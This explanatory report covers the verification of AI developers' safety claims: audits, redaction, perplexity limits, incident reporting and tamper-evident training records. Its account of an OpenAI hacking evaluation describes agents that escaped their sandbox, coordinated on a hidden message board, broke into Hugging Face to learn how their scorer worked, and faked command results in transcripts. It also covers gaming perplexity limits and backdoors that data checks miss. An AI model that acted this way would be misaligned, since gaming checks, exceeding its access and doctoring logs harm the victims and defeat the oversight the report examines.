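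METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa points out, neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself.

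Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

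In an interview, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried many more. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

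An auditor who depends on a company's permission can lose access to a subject partway through an assessment. This assessment reached no conclusion about how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, because Anthropic withdrew the planned check. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power among the measurements that outside evaluators should monitor.

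### What the public gets to read

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and describe in general terms where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

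Chiodo had objected to such a right in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first proposed it. Amodei said that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, still expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Cotra argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Brundage and colleagues accept more secrecy. They would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, but only a summary to the public.

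The compromise seems reasonable where a regulator has the staff to read the full report. Without such a regulator, the public has to rely largely on the evaluators' judgment, and METR noted that it could lose access to companies in the future because it is willing to criticize redactions.

### How long a finding lasts

Suppose auditors finish testing Northmoor's model on March 1, and on March 10 the company trains it further to make it better at chemistry. The audit report is still accurate about the old weights but may mislead anyone who uses the new ones. The strength of the evidence for claim A therefore limits how useful a good result for claim B can be.

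Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire when those conditions no longer hold. They would use occasional in-depth reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and automatic monitoring for things that change quickly. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Northmoor's chemistry training should probably trigger one too, but someone has to write that into the contract before March 10.

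Auditors who find a fault also need to return to check that it has been fixed. In 2026 METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Who pays the auditor?

Listed companies in the United States choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, which gives those firms a reason to keep their clients happy. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress limited the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms and punish poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe a waiting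 period when they move between audit work and industry.

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to hire the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. In one group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much the payment alone mattered. The repeat measurements may have mattered a good deal, and an auditor's opinion of an AI company's safety culture would be much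 harder to check that way.

AI companies have so far kept a large say in who examines them. The White House accord lets each company hire its own auditor. The EU's code of practice requires companies with high-risk models to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading labs, that would test models that companies volunteer up to 30 days before release. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing center and now runs an AI company, objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the proposal places the measurement "inside the institutions being measured". Taylor wants the center, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to publish its own tests.

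METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data. Job prospects can also make an auditor dependent on a company. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Auditors who work inside a company also risk losing their independence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Edwards calls embedding auditors alongside staff a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo worries that auditors will make friends with the people they are supposed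 to criticize, but also insists that auditors need access to people. Rotating the auditors might help, but some of what they had learned about the company would be lost.

### People and computing power

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. Few organizations have close to that range of expertise. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder. Taylor recalls that the government's original team was excellent but had neither the money nor the access to work inside the leading labs.

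Some checks need much less computing power than others. If accelerators cost $2 an hour to rent, repeating Northmoor's declared training run of 1.8 million chip-days would cost about $86 million, more than six times the sum that AVERI was hoping to raise. But an auditor who has the weights can test claim B without repeating the run. Training the model further to bring out hidden abilities might take 1% of the computation or less and cost under $1 million.

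Universities need funding for the computing that audits require. The 2020 report listed public funding for this among its ten mechanisms, and in 2024 the United States began a pilot program that gives researchers computing time. An auditor that runs its tests on the developer's machines avoids the expense, but the developer can then see what the auditor is looking for.

### The dispute over perplexity

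With so few auditors, a single number that every developer could report would save a lot of work. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called on labs to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

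Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower score means better predictions. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, that GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores are averages per token, as in the formula, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

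A company can calculate the number easily, but companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's losses (the terms −ln p) over a passage add up to 900. The average loss per token, L, is 0.90 if the company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 if it divides it into 900, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but models would still differ in their training data.

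A company could also make its model score worse on purpose to stay within a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It gives any token with a "Z" a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite.

An auditor would notice that, but a milder version is possible. Take a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 and make it give 1% of the tokens in the test text a probability of one in a billion. Each of these tokens now contributes about 20.7 to the sum, and the log-perplexity rises to

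0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.96.

The model now appears weaker than GPT-4, although it may have lost very little of its ability.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks. One is that the number does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

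The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored only 137. Kaplan also objected that companies could game the measure at almost no cost, and that a limit on pre-training would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions.

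Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and doesn't reflect the effects of later training. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a larger agreement, and they expect that outsiders would notice the worst gaming. But they think the companies would have to act in good faith or let competent auditors read their training algorithms and data. The auditors might also have to retrain the models to bring out abilities that a company had disguised. Checking this number could therefore require white-box access, internal documents and expert staff, who are already scarce.

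Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about but harder to measure. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on a question very like the last one, and its benchmark estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

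## What do incident reports show, and what do they miss?

An incident report can expose a fault that no auditor had thought of, because it begins with something that has already gone wrong, whereas auditors decide what to look for before they start.

Organizations define AI incidents differently. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm, the OECD calls it a hazard. Suppose Northmoor's model breaks out of a test environment, and an engineer cuts the connection before the model reaches anyone else's computers. Engineers in most industries would call this a near miss. Other developers could learn almost as much from it as from a successful attack, but a law that covers only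 actual harm would not require Northmoor to tell anyone.

### How incidents become known

The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, depends largely on news stories. Its editors can record a wrongful arrest or a chatbot's dangerous advice because someone outside the company saw the harm and a journalist wrote about it. They are unlikely to hear about a test that went wrong inside a laboratory.

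Companies can also tell each other about incidents confidentially. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. A company may give such a group details that it would never publish, but outsiders cannot tell what it left out. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents to a regulator. Occasionally a developer lets outsiders investigate an incident, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

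### What pilots tell NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their instructions for the approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

Two years later the United States had a confidential system for such reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send them to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA's analysts remove the names and publish many of the reports in a database. The aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate public body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes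 its findings.

AI has no close equivalent to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. A pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline, but an AI company usually decides whether anyone outside it learns of an incident. An engineer who reported one would probably fear the employer more than the regulator. Removing names from reports would also provide less anonymity than it does in aviation, because so few companies build frontier models that a description of the test might identify the developer.

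### The legal deadlines

SB 53 requires developers of models above its computing threshold to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a report has to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

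| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
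| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the version signed in December 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Companies that sign its safety chapter promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

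The public will see little of the incident reports California receives, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, but those copies may omit whatever a company calls a trade secret, according to CalMatters (2025). The first official summary is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), so no official count was available in early December 2026. The summary will contain only anonymous, combined information. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local).

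### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent (a model that can run commands by itself) must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and each other, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

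Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that an agent cannot exploit 30% to 40% of the target programs through the intended flaw. Some stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the package service, and started leaving messages there. Starting on July 8, agents also used a weakness in the service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems using login credentials they had found exposed online and flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's software.

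Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and announced the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI describes in its technical report how the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate their own research systems, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found the same storage account, and the address of OpenAI's package service, in its records of the attack. Each company had evidence that it could not explain alone. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

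OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. Around May 26 an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the package service had crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not realized that the agents were cooperating.

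### What METR's team could establish

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They reported their findings on August 26, 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

They worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

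OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could have made the agents look more uniformly hostile than they were, and it could not show how many agents had used the board. After the investigators pointed out that the records were incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board and handed over 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The investigators then drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This completeness check worked because the investigators could compare the transcripts with a second record, the board's own messages.

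Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

The investigators also reached a different conclusion about the agents' motive. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct code for any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the shortcut would have worked.

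### What remained out of reach

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence, faking the recorded result of a command in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the fakes the team found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but more skillful ones would have been harder to detect. An investigator therefore needs to know who or what could have altered a log.

The investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words or word fragments long, so they had AI agents read them. OpenAI paid for the computing, which cost about $400,000. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and one of the agents failed to make clear that the use of stolen credentials by an agent in a transcript was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no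 specific sign that the model had misled them on purpose, but they could not rule it out.

They could not run the other model, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. So they could not, for example, repeat the test with solvable tasks to see whether the agents still attacked.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The team agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The report contains a lot about what the agents did but very little about why the staff let the tests continue after June 27. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still an open question "what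 OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

### Below the threshold

California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, of the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local).

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53, as printed by FindLaw, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death, injury or property damage. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The third is loss of control of a model, but only if it kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

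KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes that last phrase to exclude OpenAI's test. This reading is debatable, because ExploitGym's designers wanted to measure hacking, not to get models to deceive OpenAI. But the state would also have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

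Even under a wider definition, the deadline would depend on what counts as discovery. If discovery means July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI went public well within any of the deadlines. If it means July 5, when responders found the compromised package service, California's 15 days would have ended on July 20, a week after the attack was over. New York's 72 hours would have ended on July 8, the day the agents set up the message board they used for the attack. An official who read a report that day might not have prevented anything, but could have asked why the tests had resumed.

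### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose Northmoor reports 12 escapes from test environments in a year and a rival reports 3. Northmoor looks worse. But if it ran 60,000 tests and the rival ran 3,000, Northmoor had one escape per 5,000 tests and the rival had one per 1,000. If the rival also reported only half of its escapes, its true rate was one in 500. In general,

number of reports = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported.

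Outsiders usually know only the number on the left. They may not know what the company counted as an incident, since the Hugging Face attack could count as one or as 700.

The share of incidents that companies report varies. In late July 2026, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures and warned that the other developers' silence did not mean they had had none. Within about two weeks, news emerged that a Meta model had also broken into another company's systems during testing. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

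A sudden rise in reports is hard to interpret. After the attack, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past training and test runs for similar behavior. A company that searches like this will find more incidents even if its models behave no worse than before.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed, by the method used earlier to estimate undiscovered flaws. Imagine that a public database holds 40 incidents from one year, a regulator has received reports of 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The database caught 12 of the regulator's 30, which suggests a total of

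40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 on neither list. Because so few incidents are on both lists, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 140.

The calculation also assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. This is seldom true, because serious attacks tend to attract both journalists and regulators, and a company may file a report only because a newspaper has already found the story. Suppose that happened with 5 of the 12 shared incidents. Without them, the regulator would have 25 reports, 7 of them also in the database, and the estimate would rise to 40 × 25 / 7, or about 143. If companies instead use the confidential channel mainly for incidents that they expect to keep out of the news, the overlap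 will be small and the estimate too high. Neither channel could have recorded an incident that nobody at the company noticed.

Researchers will not be able to match California's yearly summary to the entries in a public database, because its totals are anonymous. The Office of Emergency Services could do the matching, since it holds the original reports.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that discloses an incident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI followed such a disclosure. Customers may also leave for a competitor that has had as many incidents but published none.

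Some secrecy protects other people, because criminals can exploit a software flaw if a company describes it before the maker has fixed it. OpenAI privately told the maker of the package service about the flaws its agents had found. A company can easily justify withholding the details of a flaw until it is fixed, but that is no reason to hide the fact that an incident took place.

Competition law can make companies cautious about telling each other about incidents. Rivals that meet to discuss safety might also discuss release dates or prices, which could be illegal. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A warning about a software flaw fits that description well, but an agreement to delay a model's release because of the flaw would be much riskier legally.

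Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but they say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what they noted.

### Proposed remedies

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. When *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was posted on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board. The commenter suggested making investigations compulsory above a set level of severity if companies would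 not agree.

In November 2026 California officials recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, and say California must decide how to sort the reports it receives. If the state required a report of every blocked attempt to reach the internet, its staff might miss a serious one.

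AI incident reporting could use separate channels, as aviation does. A regulator could require prompt reports of any unauthorized access to an outside system, even if no one was hurt, and an independent body could investigate the worst cases and publish its findings. Engineers could report near misses in confidence to an organization that has no power to punish them or their employer. SB 53 already lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. According to LawAI, however, it does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, and they may be the first to notice a problem.

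### What a clean record is worth

If Northmoor says that its model cannot break into a well-defended company, one documented break-in refutes claim B. A report can also refute claim C by showing that Northmoor did not follow its published procedure. For example, the procedure might require staff to stop any test in which a model reaches the internet, while the incident records show that staff noticed a model doing so and let the test continue.

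A lack of reports cannot confirm either claim. Northmoor's model may be harmless and its staff careful, but it is also possible that nobody checked the logs or that the company decided to say nothing. By the morning of July 12, 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not reported it.

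## What can logs and training records prove?

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could reconstruct much of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts and a copy of their message board. Such records are part of an audit trail. A full audit trail for Northmoor's model would contain at least the following.

| Record | What a verifier can look up |
|---|---|
| Data | Which files went into training, in which version and order |
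| Code | The exact program that ran, and who had changed it |
| Settings | The size of the model, the random numbers used, how strongly each step changed the weights |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights, saved at intervals during training |
| Test results | Which weights the testers examined, when, and with what scores |
| Approvals | Who authorized the release, and which results they had in front of them |
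| Agents' actions | The commands that the model ran after release, and the permissions it had |

Developers already keep many of these records for their own purposes. For example, they need checkpoints to resume training after a machine fails. But the records are stored on the developers' computers, where their staff can usually edit or delete them.

### Logging under European law

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and major modifications. The rules are most specific for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified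 the result. *Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. Many were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex postponed them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also lets the AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to keep the data and documents it needs to check their compliance.

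Even in force, Article 12 would do little to verify Northmoor's five claims. It mainly covers systems in use, not the months of training before release, and it does not require providers to protect the logs against later changes. The logs may also miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check the system's work. A log can show that a manager clicked "approve" but not whether the manager had read the test results.

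### A chain of three entries

A company can make tampering with its records detectable by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two files that share a hash.

Suppose Northmoor's log has three entries. The hashes here are invented and shortened; real ones are often 64 characters long.

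1. Entry 1 reads "March 1: version 7 scores 25 on the weapons test; limit 20". Northmoor hashes it and gets 7c1e.
2. Entry 2 reads "March 2: manager approves release". Northmoor adds 7c1e to the end of the entry, hashes the whole, and gets b04a.
3. Entry 3 reads "March 3: version 7 goes into service". Northmoor adds b04a, hashes the whole, and gets 39f2.

The same day, Northmoor sends 39f2 to its auditor. In April a journalist asks about the weapons test, and someone at the company changes the 25 to a 12. The hash of entry 1 is no longer 7c1e, so the hashes of entries 2 and 3 change too. When the auditor recalculates the chain from the altered log, the result is not 39f2.

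Northmoor could recalculate all three hashes to make the altered log consistent again, but it cannot change the code in the auditor's files. A hash chain kept entirely within the company therefore offers little protection against tampering by the company itself.

To check one entry in a chain, the auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. Northmoor hashes each of the three entries separately to get A, B and C. It hashes A and B together to get AB, then hashes AB and C together to get a single code, the root, which it sends to the auditor.

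If the auditor later asks about the approval, Northmoor hands over entry 2 and the hashes A and C. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get B, combines it with A and then with C, and compares the result with the root. Entries 1 and 3 stay secret. In a log of a million entries, the auditor would need only about 20 hashes besides the entry.

The root is a cryptographic commitment, because it fixes the records without revealing them. However, an outsider could guess that a short entry reads "approved", hash the guess and compare the hashes, so Northmoor should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

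### Entries that were never true

If a Northmoor employee writes 12 on March 1 although the model scored 25, the chain will preserve the false score. If the company runs a second test, dislikes the result and never logs it, the chain will have no gap. Hashing the finished transcripts of OpenAI's agents would likewise have preserved the results the agents had faked.

A company can reduce the opportunity for such falsehoods by having machines write the entries as events happen and by sending an outsider a hash of the log more often, such as hourly instead of monthly. The company could still keep two logs and show each verifier a different one, but the verifiers can detect this by comparing hashes.

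Omissions are harder to find, and finding them usually requires a second record, such as the message board in the Hugging Face investigation. An auditor of Northmoor might compare the test log with bills for computing time or the testing team's calendars. Entries that a chip signs itself would be harder for staff to invent, if the chip is trustworthy.

### Repeating parts of the training

A verifier can test a training record more directly than a note of approval, because training is a calculation that the verifier can partly repeat. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses the term "training transcript" for the data, settings and saved weights together. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, about $86 million in Northmoor's case. Recomputation therefore usually means repeating a sample of the declared work to check whether it gives the declared result.

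*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early way to verify training records. It was meant to let a company prove that it had trained a model that someone later stole, or check training that it had paid others to do. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps to the next, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the saved weights. To save computing time, the verifier repeats only the stretches where the weights changed most, on the theory that forged records contain unusually large jumps.

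They tried this on two image-recognition networks. When they repeated single steps of the smaller network's training, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained networks. When they repeated the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, it was about 95%. A verifier who repeated the full run could hardly have told an honest record from an unrelated model, so verifiers have to compare short stretches of training.

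Repeating shorter stretches of training requires more checkpoints. The networks made 200 passes through their data, with 390 steps per pass. Repeating one 39-step stretch per pass would take a tenth of the computation of the original training, but the developer would have to save ten checkpoints per pass instead of the usual one.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) withdrew much of that assurance in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showing that someone with the finished weights could produce false records that passed the check with a fraction of the work earlier forgeries required. One weakness is that the check's tolerance must be wide enough for honest errors, and nobody has a precise theory of how large those are. Forgers can also prepare more easily when verifiers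 use a known rule to choose which stretches of training to check. Fang and colleagues concluded that no provably secure version was possible without a better understanding of how training works.

A training record may also pass verification while listing the wrong data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer can replace some training examples in the record with others that change the weights in almost the same way. This matters little to a company proving that it did the work, but it is central to claim D.

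### Checking which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a scheme called proof-of-training-data. Northmoor would hash its dataset before training and use the result to generate both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the data would completely change the order, so the company could not easily invent a more innocent dataset afterward and fit it to the finished weights.

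The verifier then relies on the fact that a model, just after training on a passage, predicts it somewhat better than comparable text it has never seen. This advantage gradually fades. If a checkpoint does not show it on the data that supposedly came just before, the record is suspect, and the verifier can rerun that stretch of training. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the cost of training, or about $1.1 million for Northmoor, before any reruns.

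In experiments with a small language model, these tests exposed records that joined two separate training runs, records with invented checkpoints, and runs that had skipped part of the declared data. Undeclared extra data was harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test for text it does not know about. Rerunning the affected stretch of training revealed the addition even when it was only 5%, but the verifier had to choose that stretch to rerun.

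Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training. It therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger switches on, since a developer may need only a few examples to create one. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training. This is a serious gap because much of recent models' ability comes from that kind of training.

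### Why identical jobs disagree

Honestly repeating a training run gives slightly different weights because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

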